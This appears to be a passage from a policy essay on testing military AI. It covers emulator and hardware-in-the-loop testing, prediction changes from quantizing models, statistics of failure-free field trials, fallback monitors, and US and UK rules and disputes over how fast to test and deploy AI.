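Testers can only estimate p and v, and they have to defend their estimates, though the record of similar systems gives some guidance. In one count of F-35 defects, engineers found 23% only after the software had gone to test aircraft, which would suggest a v of roughly 0.77 for the laboratories. But more laboratory testing might have caught some of those defects, and the count leaves out any that nobody had found. A team that sets v at 1 assumes its conclusion, because the formula then gives zero. The choice of p also affects the result, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 changes the 9% to 29%.

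### Checking the emulator against the device

Testers can raise v by using differential testing against the real device to find and correct the emulator's own errors, as Jiang and colleagues did with QEMU and four ARM boards. The emulated processor and the real one have to match closely, or a difference between two chips will look like an emulator error. QEMU had no model of the newest board's exact processor, so the researchers chose the nearest one. The test programs took about 45 minutes of processor time on QEMU and between 1.5 and 13 hours on the boards. Engineers spend far longer than this working out why the results differ, and they need to repeat the check when the emulator or the chip changes.

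An emulator can be accurate in one respect and wrong in another, so Singh and colleagues want testers to check the particular channel a claim depends on. For instance, a realistic picture of a robot's grip is no evidence that the simulated contact force is right. An emulator that executes every instruction correctly may still deliver a drone's camera frames at the wrong times.

Singh and colleagues describe SIMPLER, a method for testing simulators. It runs robot controllers on matching real and simulated tasks and checks whether the controllers rank in the same order on both. This would help the drone's maker choose between two recognisers, but it would not establish how often the better one fails.

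### Comparing the deployed build with the original network

Differential testing can also compare the deployed build with the trained network before conversion, called the reference model. The test pictures don't need labels, so the method takes little work, and it finds changes that an accuracy score doesn't show.

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four widely used tools and compared their decisions with the originals'. All 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every decision. Four 8-bit image builds kept their accuracy to within one percentage point, but each changed more than 2% of the labels on 7,854 pictures:

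| Network and conversion tool | Labels changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50, ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 |
| ResNet-50, LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| DeiT tiny, LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |

The first build corrected 102 of the original network's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones, so its accuracy hardly changed. In a typical change, the original network gave a dog a 14% chance of being a golden retriever and a 12% chance of being a cocker spaniel, and the converted network classified it as a cocker spaniel.

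Because most of the changes affected close calls like this one, Rane could find them with few pictures. Before converting anything, he chose 200 pictures from a separate pool of 2,000, taking those on which the original's top two labels were closest. He treated even one changed label among the 200 as a warning. This test flagged all 40 image builds that changed at least 0.5% of labels in the full comparison, and none of the 27 full-precision builds that changed nothing. With 200 random pictures, the same rule missed two of the 40. One 8-bit build changed the labels of 51 close calls but only 10 random pictures. The drone's maker could collect frames in which the recogniser ranks "tractor" only just above "troop carrier", and run them through every new build.

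Testers can also create inputs on which a network's decision is close. *TensorFuzz* (2018) compared 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a network that reads handwritten digits. The two versions agreed on the entire standard test set. A fuzzer, which repeatedly altered images to make the versions disagree, succeeded for 70% of the examples tried, while the same number of random alterations produced no disagreements.

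Accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of fault. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), one way of rounding a network to 3 bits gave higher accuracy than two alternatives but worse behaviour near the decision boundary, where two labels score equally.

Some faults lie far from any decision boundary, so the test set needs ordinary pictures too. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) found a few disagreements where the original network was very confident, all of them in one 8-bit format. In Rane's study, 8-bit conversion badly damaged two small networks designed for phones, changing many of their confident decisions as well as the close ones.

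Rane ran the phone software on desktop processors, and the drone's maker should not do the same. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same 8-bit model file on several kinds of hardware. Two chips that used the same integer routines agreed on all 1,000 pictures, while pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. With the 32-bit version, every pair tested agreed on all 1,000. One of the disagreeing pairs was two ARM processors, so the identical 8-bit results that other researchers obtained across ARM generations do not hold for every ARM chip. On a Qualcomm neural-network chip, accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% because the chip's software ignored the step sizes stored in the file. The model still compiled and ran without an error message.

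Speed tests can also mislead when they are run on different hardware. Shin's 8-bit model ran 1.83 times as fast as the 32-bit one on a Raspberry Pi 5, but 1.76 times slower on an Intel desktop. An engineer who timed it only on the desktop would have rejected the format that was faster on the Raspberry Pi.

If a comparison finds no differences, that result applies only to the build tested. When Rane made two builds with identical settings but calibrated them on different samples of 256 pictures, they disagreed on 3.44% of the test pictures. The comparison also cannot reveal a mistake that the reference model already makes. If that model classifies snow-covered trucks as rocks, the deployed build will probably do the same, and the comparison will show no difference.

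### Long runs and deliberate faults on the bench

A hardware-in-the-loop run shows the effects of heat, real timing and errors that build up slowly, provided it lasts as long as a real mission. Starliner's joint launch simulation stopped too early, Ariane 5's simulated flights left out the real inertial units, and the Patriot's clock error became serious only after many hours. If the drone waits on a launcher for 12 hours and then flies for two, the bench run should last 14 hours without a restart. One bench can complete about 50 such runs in a month.

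Testers should record every delay from the camera to the control surfaces, because an average can hide the worst ones. Suppose the drone normally responds in 60 milliseconds, but one frame in 10,000 takes two seconds. The average rises by only 0.2 milliseconds, yet at 30 frames a second the drone takes two seconds to respond about every five and a half minutes. Singh and colleagues also warn that the simulator on the bench must stay synchronized with the real board, since a pause in the simulated world distorts the measured response. The world outside the board is still simulated, so errors in that model also affect the bench results.

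On the same bench, testers can inject faults, or cause them on purpose, to see how the system responds. They might cut the power to one board, freeze the camera or hold back a message for three seconds. For each fault, they need to write down beforehand what the drone should do, or they will be tempted to accept whatever it does. Singh and colleagues recommend sending the software outdated commands when it first moves to real hardware, and checking that its recovery does not silently restore control that it should have lost. For an emergency stop, they want testers to record what triggered it, how long the relay took and where the moving parts ended up under load.

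Fault injection is slow when testers try faults in combination. Twenty faults form 190 pairs, which take 95 hours to test at half an hour each. Testers also tend to choose faults that are easy to cause. But planted faults can give them some evidence about v, the share of faults that emulator tests catch. If testers put 50 known faults into the software and the emulator tests catch 30, then 0.6 is a reasonable estimate of v, as long as the planted faults resemble natural ones.

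### How much a clean field trial proves

If the drone fails in a fraction r of flights and the flights are independent, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this chance is 5%. For small r, it works out as

r ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean flights, the limit is 1%. A drone that really failed in 1% of flights would have only about a 5% chance of such a record.

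Drug researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. Those questions also apply to field trials, because a report of 300 successful flights means little if nobody checked whether the drone followed the right truck.

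The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients grouped by age and sex. If only 40 of the drone's 300 flights were over snow, the limit for snow is 3/40, or 7.5%.

Low failure rates take a long time to demonstrate. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the drone would have to make 30,000 flights without a failure, which would take more than eight years at ten a day. One failure in 300 flights raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new build and, strictly, have to start counting again.

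Field trials are seldom independent. For weather, three hundred flights by one crew, over one training area, in one dry week are closer to a single trial than to three hundred. Salako and Zhao (2022) give further reasons for dependence in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Failures can cluster when a system receives a series of similar inputs that all trigger the same fault. Successes can also cluster, if the tests are too easy or a faulty pass/fail check overlooks failures.

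Salako and Zhao use a model with two numbers: x, the overall failure rate, and λ, the chance that the trial after a failure also fails. The chance of n clean trials is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ, the chance that a failure is followed by another, equals the overall failure rate x, the flights are independent and the chance of n clean flights is (1 − x)ⁿ. Suppose the drone fails in 1% of flights overall, but a failure is followed by another 90% of the time, perhaps because fog lasts for days. The chance of 300 clean flights is then 73%, compared with 5% if the flights were independent. Testers would need almost 3,000 clean flights to get the assurance that 300 independent ones give. If λ is 1, the chance of a clean record is 99% however many flights they make, so more flights add no confidence.

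Salako and Zhao also calculated how much confidence is justified for a cautious assessor who thinks the trials are probably independent but allows a small chance that they are positively correlated. In the worst case consistent with those beliefs, confidence rises with the first clean trials, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean record could come from either a reliable system or tests that cannot fail. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that a record without failures can justify less confidence than one with some. In other cases, assuming independence makes little or no difference, so testers have to check its effect each time. They can reduce the problem by spreading flights over different places, seasons, crews and aircraft, and by reporting that spread along with the total.

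Adding emulated runs to the count of real ones would not help, because 10,000 emulated flights and 300 real ones are not 10,300 trials of the same thing. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that military testers need methods for combining evidence of different fidelity. Combining results is currently hard because contractors, developmental testers and operational testers work in separate organisations with different aims. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) considers comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter a model's output and because developers change the systems quickly. Both also make it risky to generalise from the tests that testers do run.

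### Limited release and fallback modes

Some faults will survive all this, so armed forces can limit the harm by giving the drone to a few users first. Suppose an army has bought 500 drones that each fly twice a day, and an undiscovered fault causes a crash in 1% of flights. If one unit receives ten drones, it will make 300 flights in 15 days. It will have a 95% chance of at least one crash and can expect about three. If the army issues all 500 drones at once, it can expect about 150 crashes in the same period.

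A limited release works only if somebody collects the evidence and has the authority to stop it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written at the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, calls for developers to plan this before fielding. The plan covers what to monitor, who reviews it and which events trigger a new assessment. Under the framework, approval lasts only while the system stays within its defined scope, remains effective and poses acceptable risks. The framework also calls for checks that each fielded system has the correct software configuration, which for the drone means confirming that it carries the build that passed testing.

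The logs need to put disturbances, the drone's responses and human actions on one timeline. Otherwise, as Singh and colleagues point out, a reviewer cannot tell whether a system recovered by itself or a supervisor rescued it. Even good logs from a first release can give too favourable a picture of the drone, because the first unit may be in a quiet area and an opponent may not develop countermeasures until the drone is common.

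A fallback mode limits the harm from a single failure. A simple monitor checks a few quantities and hands control to a simpler program when one of them leaves its safe range. For example, if the newest processed camera frame is more than half a second old, the drone could stop following the truck and circle at a fixed height. The monitor works the same way whether heat, a full queue or a compiler fault caused the delay, so it can catch faults that nobody predicted. It will not detect the error if the recogniser promptly reports the wrong vehicle.

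The fallback needs tests of its own. If the monitor runs on the same overheated processor as the recogniser, it may react too late. If the drone flies home by satellite navigation, a false navigation signal can mislead both the normal program and the fallback. The monitor can also interrupt missions unnecessarily. If it checks ten times a second and raises one false alarm per million checks, it will do so about once every 28 flying hours. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend using degraded sensors to test monitors for both false and missed interventions.

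### The weakest necessary evidence

Somebody then has to decide what all this evidence supports. Singh and colleagues propose a cautious rule, under which a claim about deployment is no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. They grade evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong in up to fifteen respects, such as timing, sensing and resistance to attack. If the public evidence is too thin to grade, they count it as absent. For a claim D, assessors pick out the necessary respects, meaning those whose failure would be enough to invalidate the claim. The claim's grade is then capped at

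L(D) = min e(d),

the lowest grade e(d) among the necessary respects d.

One of their worked examples concerns the claim that a self-driving car is safe on real city streets, based on its very good results in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. Testers can control the simulated scenarios precisely, which earns a strong grade, and the simulated sensors and surroundings earn a moderate one. But nobody has measured the timing on the car's own hardware or compared the simulated results with real driving, so both of those grades are weak, and so is the claim. A million more simulated journeys would not raise the claim's grade. Nor would measuring the timing alone, because the comparison with real driving would still be weak. A narrower claim, that the software handled the recorded scenarios in the simulator, can be strong if the records are complete.

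The rule does not give a probability that the car is safe. Even if every grade were strong, the car could still be unsafe, because parts that pass separately can fail in combination.

The rule could block useful systems. No army can rehearse against an opponent's secret tactics, so some necessary evidence about a combat system will always be weak. Waiting has drawbacks too, since a patrol without a drone has to scout on foot. The rule also gives the same grade to a system with one weak point as to a system that is weak throughout. Kapusta and colleagues write that the Department of Defense must field AI faster than it has in the past, and that nobody can show a system to be entirely free of risk.

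When evidence is weak, Singh and colleagues mainly suggest narrowing the claim. The evidence may be too weak to support unrestricted use of the drone, but good enough for daytime reconnaissance over farmland with an operator watching. Another option is to change the system. If an independent fallback keeps the drone above a minimum height and inside a boundary, the claim that it will not hit people on the ground may no longer depend on the recogniser. The fallback then needs its own strong evidence on sensing, timing and control, but it is a smaller and simpler program.

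The rule also limits only what people may claim, so a commander can still decide to use a drone backed by weak evidence if the need is urgent. Under Kapusta and colleagues' framework, the people responsible should explicitly accept the remaining risk. This largely answers the objection, because the drone can still be used without anyone pretending that it has passed tests it hasn't.

The rule's practical value depends on who chooses the necessary respects and assigns the grades. Singh and colleagues admit that some of those choices are matters of judgement, and they have not tested whether systems with low grades fail more often. Narrow claims also hold only if users stay within their limits. If the army approves the drone only for farmland in daylight, the software or an officer has to stop a unit from flying it over a town at night.

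## What military rules require beyond simulation

US law allows simulation to support almost any decision about a military system, but it cannot be the only evidence for putting a major weapon into full production. Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production, the first limited batches, until it has completed initial operational testing. An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or design documents does not count as this testing. Congress enacted the section in 1989, and it does not mention AI.

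Under the same section, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office criticised the F-35's laboratories, must approve the test plan in writing and decides how many copies of the weapon the testers need. After the tests, the Director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon cannot make its final decision on full production until the defence committees of Congress have that report. The manufacturer's employees may take part in the tests only to do work they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. A company that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for evaluating it.

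A programme that ran a million simulated missions and one week of live ones would not be relying "exclusively" on simulation. The section sets no minimum amount of live testing, so any minimum has to come from the Director's judgement of the plan. The Director's verdict applies only to the items the testers used, so if the factory later switches to a different processor and engineers recompile the model for it, the verdict does not cover the new build.

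The section does not apply to most military AI. It covers major programmes that buy a large weapon system, certain large parts of those programmes, and elements of missile defence. The reconnaissance drone would normally cost too little to qualify, and it carries no weapon. A language model that summarises patrol reports is not a weapon either. Adding a new neural network to an aircraft already in full production requires no further production decision, so it does not trigger the rule. The Pentagon may also put a major weapon into operational use before the full-production decision. The Director must then report to Congress as soon as practicable, but the Pentagon does not have to wait for the report before using the weapon.

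### Rules for the model inside the system

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) comes closer to covering the faults that emulators miss. It governs the operational testing of AI systems, large or small, that the department buys through its regular acquisition routes. Testers must evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it. They must also consider the effects of compressing or converting the model for a different platform, which can change many of its answers but barely affect its average score.

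The duty to "consider" those effects is weak. The manual does not state how many changed labels are acceptable, and it does not require a comparison with the original network, although it lists differential testing as a method testers can use. It also lets testers install the trained model on the planned hardware and software, in another operational environment, or in a mixed environment that combines real equipment and people with simulated ones. A drone's test team could therefore arguably comply without running the recogniser on the drone's own board.

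The rules on test data are stricter. Developers and testers share one set of test data, but the testers also need an independent set that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the other sets. It must include conditions unlike those in training and allow for faulty inputs. For the drone, that might mean snow, a dirty lens and incomplete camera frames. A recogniser that had adapted to the developer's test pictures would probably do worse on this set.

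The manual treats simulation as a complement to live data and requires simulators to undergo verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that a simulator works as its designers intended, and validation checks that it matches the real world closely enough for its purpose. Accreditation is the official decision to accept the simulator for that purpose. A simulator whose camera frames are always crisp might therefore be accredited for testing route planning but not for testing the recogniser.

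Testers also have to record the exact hardware and software of their simulated environments. When the department negotiates a contract, testers are supposed to seek access to the developer's emulators and interface control documents. An outside tester could then look for mistakes that were carried from a document into both the software and the emulator used to test it. The documents would not have been enough in Starliner's case, because they left out the second thruster map.

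As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced types. It covers the drone's recogniser, because that learned from labelled photographs, but not a neural network that learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator, or a language model on a classified network. The department's general rules on operational testing can still apply to these excluded systems, but were not written for their particular faults. The department promised to extend the manual to such systems once methods for testing them had matured.

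Weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy come under a second set of rules, whatever their price. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires realistic developmental and operational testing, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to act in unintended ways. The department issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and last revised it in 2023. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive sets no specific testing protocols for newer AI.

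The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing national security AI within 120 days, but these go to White House officials first and may stay classified. A planned AI test range depends on funding from Congress. The department must also bring its other AI policies into line with the memorandum, so Manual 5000.101 may change too.

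The department's two 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing contain more practical detail than any of these rules, including the advice to check simulated results against physical tests. But they are guidance, so programmes are not required to follow them.

### An assessment team and a sandbox task force

In December 2025, the U.S. Congress ordered a broader system of assessment through its yearly defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to form a team from across the department by June 2026. By June 2027, the team must write a framework with performance standards, documentation requirements and test procedures for AI models. The department then has until January 2028 to assess every major AI system against the framework.

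A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. It must also support military operations or the department's own administration, which covers nearly everything the department does. This definition suits a language model with thousands of users, but it would probably exclude an armed drone with 200 operators, even though a weapon can be dangerous with few users. The law also lets the team decide whether simulated results are enough and whether testers have to use the target platform.

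*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) requires a task force on AI sandboxes to be set up by 1 April 2026. The section defines a sandbox as a secure, isolated computing environment where people with varying levels of skill can experiment with, train, test and develop AI "without affecting operational systems". The task force must collect the Defense Department's common requirements, list existing sandboxes, write guidance for users, and simplify the security approvals a sandbox needs before it can run.

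Under this definition, a sandbox must be isolated but need not resemble the processor or network on which the model will run. Ordinary servers would qualify if they were secure, cut off from working systems and easy to use. Yet Congress wants people to build, evaluate and deploy models through these sandboxes. A sandbox result for the drone's recogniser would be useful early evidence, about as informative as a photograph test or a software-in-the-loop run, but it would not show how the deployed build behaves on a hot circuit board.

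It is unclear whether the department has set up the task force. Its chair had to brief the defence committees by 1 August, but the law does not require a public report, so the task force may exist without a public announcement. Collins (2026), in *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*, describes a different body with a similar name, which the Pentagon's AI office created in May. That body is a 180-day pilot led by two captains, who place technical experts in operational units to get more AI into daily use. The section 1534 task force is supposed to deal with test environments and include the chief information officers of the armed services and combatant commands.

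The Pentagon's chief AI officer heads both the assessment team and the sandbox task force. That official's office is now called the Super Intelligence Office, because a presidential order in September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the federal government. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's website now names only two officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs its best-known programme, the Maven command and targeting software. An outsider would therefore have trouble finding out who is responsible for assessing a particular model.

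The same office must also measure how quickly the department deploys AI and report on it at least monthly, so one official is responsible for both the speed of adoption and the quality of assessment. Section 4171 avoids that conflict for major weapons because the Director who judges a weapon does not run the programme that builds it.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This requirement applies whatever the programme costs. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

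An Article 36 review often depends on test results, though the article does not prescribe any kind of test. A lawyer has to judge, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target. For an armed version of the drone, that depends partly on how often the recogniser mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. If the error rate in the file comes from a simulator, or from the network before conversion, the lawyer may approve a weapon that behaves differently from the one the army receives.

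Britain's Ministry of Defence sets out its own requirements in JSP 936, a policy on dependable AI published in November 2024. The policy applies the ministry's ethical principles, including reliability, to AI throughout its life, and makes senior officers responsible for ensuring that projects follow those principles. It covers AI in general, including cheap systems that section 4171 would not cover. But it is an internal policy, so the ministry can rewrite it without asking Parliament, whereas the Pentagon cannot set aside section 4171 on its own.

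In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the U.S. Congress added provisions on legal reviews to an earlier law about approving and deploying autonomous weapons. These reviews matter more now because the Pentagon has moved to make its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If a supplier's contract no longer rules out a use, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies limit it.

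Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memorandum Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 asks lawyers to finish such reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. That may be enough time to review a net gun, but nobody could organise a new field trial of an interceptor that uses machine learning in 10 days, so the lawyers can only read the test results they receive.

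### The dispute over testing speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy sets a 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models and treats slow testing as a danger in itself. Announcing the new approach, Hegseth said the department would treat obstacles in testing, data sharing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". According to the War Department, a "barrier removal SWAT team" can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law, and can refer other delays to the deputy secretary.

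Hegseth and the White House have several reasons for this. The White House argues that earlier administrations' bureaucracy slowed the adoption of AI while rivals fielded it with little regard for human oversight. It also wants to close the gap between the models available to the public and to national security staff. The most concrete reason is in the counter-drone memorandum, which tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system, and a base could be attacked before testing is finished.

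That memorandum also limits repeat safety reviews. If one service has already cleared a component, configuration and use, the others must use its documentation to speed up their own approvals. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves effort when the systems are identical, but whether it is safe depends on what officials consider a material change. An official could easily treat a recompiled model as the same system because it has the same name and training, even though some of its answers may have changed.

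The military can approve weapons faster without testing them less. The GAO made 13 recommendations in a December 2025 report, which *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes as an effort to get weapons to troops sooner by updating the Pentagon's test policies. The GAO found that those policies left out four leading practices, according to Executive Gov's *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies*. The department has since moved in this direction for software with a new instruction that connects operational evaluation to the automated pipelines that build, check and release it, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Such a pipeline could test every new build of the drone's software within hours, but it would catch hardware faults only if engineers connected the drone's real boards to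 it.

Kane and Chaudhry accept much of the case for speed and consider the removal of the old barriers necessary and overdue. They object that the department set the 30-day rule and left the method to later guidance, without building the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. The older approach of testing a system once and then deploying it indefinitely suits software that does one task and stays fixed, whereas a language model does many tasks and its makers keep changing it.

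Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models gave invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, and newer models have probably improved. The wide range is still a good reason to test a model on each task it will perform, because a low error rate on one task is weak evidence of a low rate on another. Kane and Chaudhry also worry that fluent answers with precise coordinates will make operators too trusting. They add that rushed testing can backfire, because operators who don't know how a model fails may learn to distrust it and stop using it. The department missed a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

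Their criticism of the June memorandum goes a little too far. They write that it requires the department to deploy new models within a month and names no office responsible for assurance. The one-month deadline comes from the January strategy, and the memorandum does assign the work on standard test methods to the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the Director of National Intelligence. They are right that it provides no money for the work.

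The GAO has since published some evidence on capacity. It surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which included systems that identify targets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's own principles for responsible AI. The division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The sample was small and included some early-stage projects, but a shortage of trained staff would affect all 300.

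The operational test office has shrunk too. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He described the functions it was losing as redundant and not required by law. The office's legal duties did not shrink, so fewer people now have to judge the test plans for every major weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the Secretary may not eliminate certain teams that attack systems during operational tests without first giving Congress a formal certification.

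A 30-day deadline limits how well reviewers can rule out rare errors. Suppose it takes 10 days to install a new language model on a classified network, and reviewers then check 200 answers a day for the remaining 20. If they find no serious error in those 4,000 answers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/4,000, or 0.075%. If a million people then ask the model one question a day, errors at that rate would number about 750 a day. With a 90-day deadline, the reviewers could check 16,000 answers, and finding no serious errors would lower the limit to about 190 a day. Both figures assume the reviewers ask the same kinds of questions as the users.

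During the extra 60 days, however, those million people would keep using the old model. If it makes 2,000 serious errors a day, the delay causes more errors than it prevents, even if the new model is as bad as the shorter test allows. If the old model makes only 100 a day, the longer test may well be worth the wait. Hegseth's argument is therefore strongest where the new system clearly improves on a poor one and people can correct its mistakes. It is much weaker for a weapon, because one undetected fault can kill people before anyone can correct it.

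The detailed rules on AI are the easiest for the barrier removal team to waive. Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09 cover integration, accredited simulations and realistic tests of autonomous weapons. Much of what they require is department policy, which the team could set aside wherever no statute requires the same thing. The team cannot waive section 4171, but that section covers only major weapons and has no rule on converted models.
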